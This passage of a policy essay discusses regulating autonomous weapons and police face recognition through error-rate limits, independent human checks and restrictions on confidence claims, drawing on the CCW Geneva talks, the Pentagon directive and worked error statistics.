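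In 2026 the White House ordered the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* recommends using the update to clarify which targets count as selected by a person. If a commander sends drones against a particular formation of tanks and the tanks scatter before the drones arrive, the directive doesn't make clear whether the drones may hunt for individual tanks that seem to have belonged to the formation. If they may, the drones would be identifying the targets instead of the commander.

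International talks have moved slowly. On November 21, 2026, the 128 countries in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons ended a conference in Geneva without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The convention works by consensus, and the United States and Russia were among those opposed, Jurist reports. The countries instead told an expert group to draft an international instrument in 2027 and 2028, and postponed the decision on whether it will be binding. The Swiss chair called this a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the outcome. It had argued in August that the group's draft was already enough to start negotiations.

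The draft doesn't settle the dispute between Sari and the ICRC. It requires "assessment of legal obligations by a human", which could mean that a person must make every legal assessment or only that a person must be accountable for it. Its definition also covers only weapons that identify, select and attack a target without an operator's intervention, which excludes a system like Lavender that proposes targets for officers to approve. Blanchard and Bruun (2025) point out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* that a false identification by such a system does harm only if a person acts on it, but that the person may become a "passive approver". A military could then avoid the rules for autonomous weapons by adding an officer who approves everything.

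### Limiting the error rate

Future laws could limit errors, require checks or restrict claims. A law that limits errors might forbid police to use a face recognition program with a false positive probability above 1 in 10,000. An independent laboratory would test the program on photos its maker had never seen, including photos of people who aren't in the database. By the 3/*n* rule, the laboratory would need about 30,000 independent trials without a false match to show that the program meets the limit. That is feasible for software, since one test can serve every police force that uses the same version. For many kinds of camera, nobody will collect enough trials to enforce a limit of 1 in a million.

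Makers could tune a program to the test, or change the program afterwards. Police could run blurry screenshots through a program that passed its test on good portraits. The choice of measure matters too. The Lieber Institute's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), by the law professor Charles Trumbull, describes a hypothetical drone that correctly recognizes 99 percent of armored vehicles but mistakes 10 percent of school buses for them. The table shows what the drone would do in three areas if it attacked everything it identified as an armored vehicle.

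| Armored vehicles | School buses | Vehicles hit | Buses hit | Share of strikes that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 99 | 1 | 99% |
| 20 | 20 | about 20 | 2 | 91% |
| 5 | 200 | about 5 | 20 | 20% |

If the law limited only the share of strikes that are wrong, an army could pass by testing the drone where there are few buses. A limit on the share of buses the drone attacks would be harder to evade. Trumbull suggests flying the drone only at night, when buses are empty, and keeping it 500 feet from schools. These restrictions reduce harm without improving the drone's recognition, and a regulator can check a flight plan more easily than a neural network.

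Testing is expensive, especially if every software update requires a new test, so a law could require a full test only for changes that affect recognition. Secrecy is a more serious objection for weapons, because published results would show an enemy which objects the weapons misidentify. A government inspector could see the results in private, but the public would have to trust the inspector. NIST declined a similar arrangement with DNA laboratories for that reason. An advantage of a limit on errors is that the testing happens before use, so it doesn't delay a Patriot crew.

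But the limit covers only the part of the identification tested by the laboratory, so it does not cover the Fargo detectives' mistake about the photo.

### Requiring two checks

Independent reviewers with access to the rest of the evidence could have caught Fargo's mistake. A law could require two such reviewers, each recording a verdict before seeing the system's answer or the other's. An auditor could read the logs and, more usefully, count the disagreements. Suppose a program's stated error rate is 1 in 1,000 matches and reviewers catch 95 percent of errors. If both figures are right, reviewers should reject nine or ten of 10,000 matches, and the chance that they would reject none is less than 1 in 10,000. If a department's reviewers have approved 10,000 matches in a row, the program probably makes fewer errors than stated or the reviewers miss more than 5 percent of them. Planting known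 errors among the matches, as in blind proficiency tests, would show which explanation is right.

Reviewers can evade the rule by glancing at the screen and signing, or by agreeing on the answer beforehand. They could also reject a few correct matches to make their disagreement rate look acceptable. Planted errors help against all three tactics, provided the reviewers can't recognize them.

Human confirmation takes modest staff time if police check only the matches they want to act on. Checking 1,000 matches twice, at 15 minutes per check, takes 500 hours, about a quarter of one employee's working year. Secrecy is a smaller obstacle than with error tests, because a judge can examine a log without publishing it. But the person arrested also needs access to the log, or many breaches will never be discovered.

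The strongest objection to requiring human confirmation is that some decisions have to be made too quickly for it. If a law required two independent checks from a Patriot crew, two people would probably sign off without investigating. The EU's exception for disproportionate checks may be meant for emergencies, but it can cover whole fields such as policing, where most arrests can wait. A better exception would depend on how much time is available. It would not have applied to Dillon's arrest, which wasn't urgent. For weapons that leave no time for a check, limits on where they operate and what they target offer more protection.

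### Restricting claims

The third kind of rule would forbid anyone to state more confidence than tests support. A maker couldn't claim a higher likelihood ratio than its system's record of error-free trials justifies. A detective couldn't call a raw match score a "93% match" in a warrant application, and an immigration agency couldn't call a match "definitive". A court could check such claims against the test report. Complying would also cost makers little, because the rule wouldn't require any particular level of accuracy, and a weak system would remain legal as long as its maker described it as weak.

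Sellers could evade a calibration requirement by replacing the number with "strong match", which might leave people more overconfident than a similarity score does. The law would need to prescribe a standard statement that includes the tested false positive probability and a warning that the right person may not be in the database. An officer might still ignore that statement, as Kilmer allegedly ignored his department's policy.

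Companies may object that their test results are trade secrets. A company could keep its results secret by making no claim, but police would then have to treat its system's output only as a lead. The rule would cause no delay when someone uses the system.

A law could require calibration even for a machine that acts by itself, though nobody reads its confidence before it acts. Acting without asking implies that the system's confidence exceeds the threshold for action, and the law could require its operator to show that this confidence is justified. Before a software agent could delete accounts without asking, its operator would need test results that support the threshold. For a weapon, the military would have to show that tests support the confidence level set before launch. It could do this in the legal review of new weapons that Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions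 already requires, and that review can remain secret.

Restricting claims is the easiest of the three to adopt, and judges could start at once by asking what a match score means before they sign a warrant. Police should also need two independent checks before an arrest, because they usually have time and because the checks can catch errors that arise outside the software. A limit on errors makes the most sense for programs that many agencies share, because one test can prevent the same mistake in many places. The Geneva draft already includes a call for weapons whose critical functions are reliable and traceable. The expert group could add that no weapon may act on a confidence level its tests don't support, which would give "reliable" a specific meaning without requiring any country to publish its thresholds.
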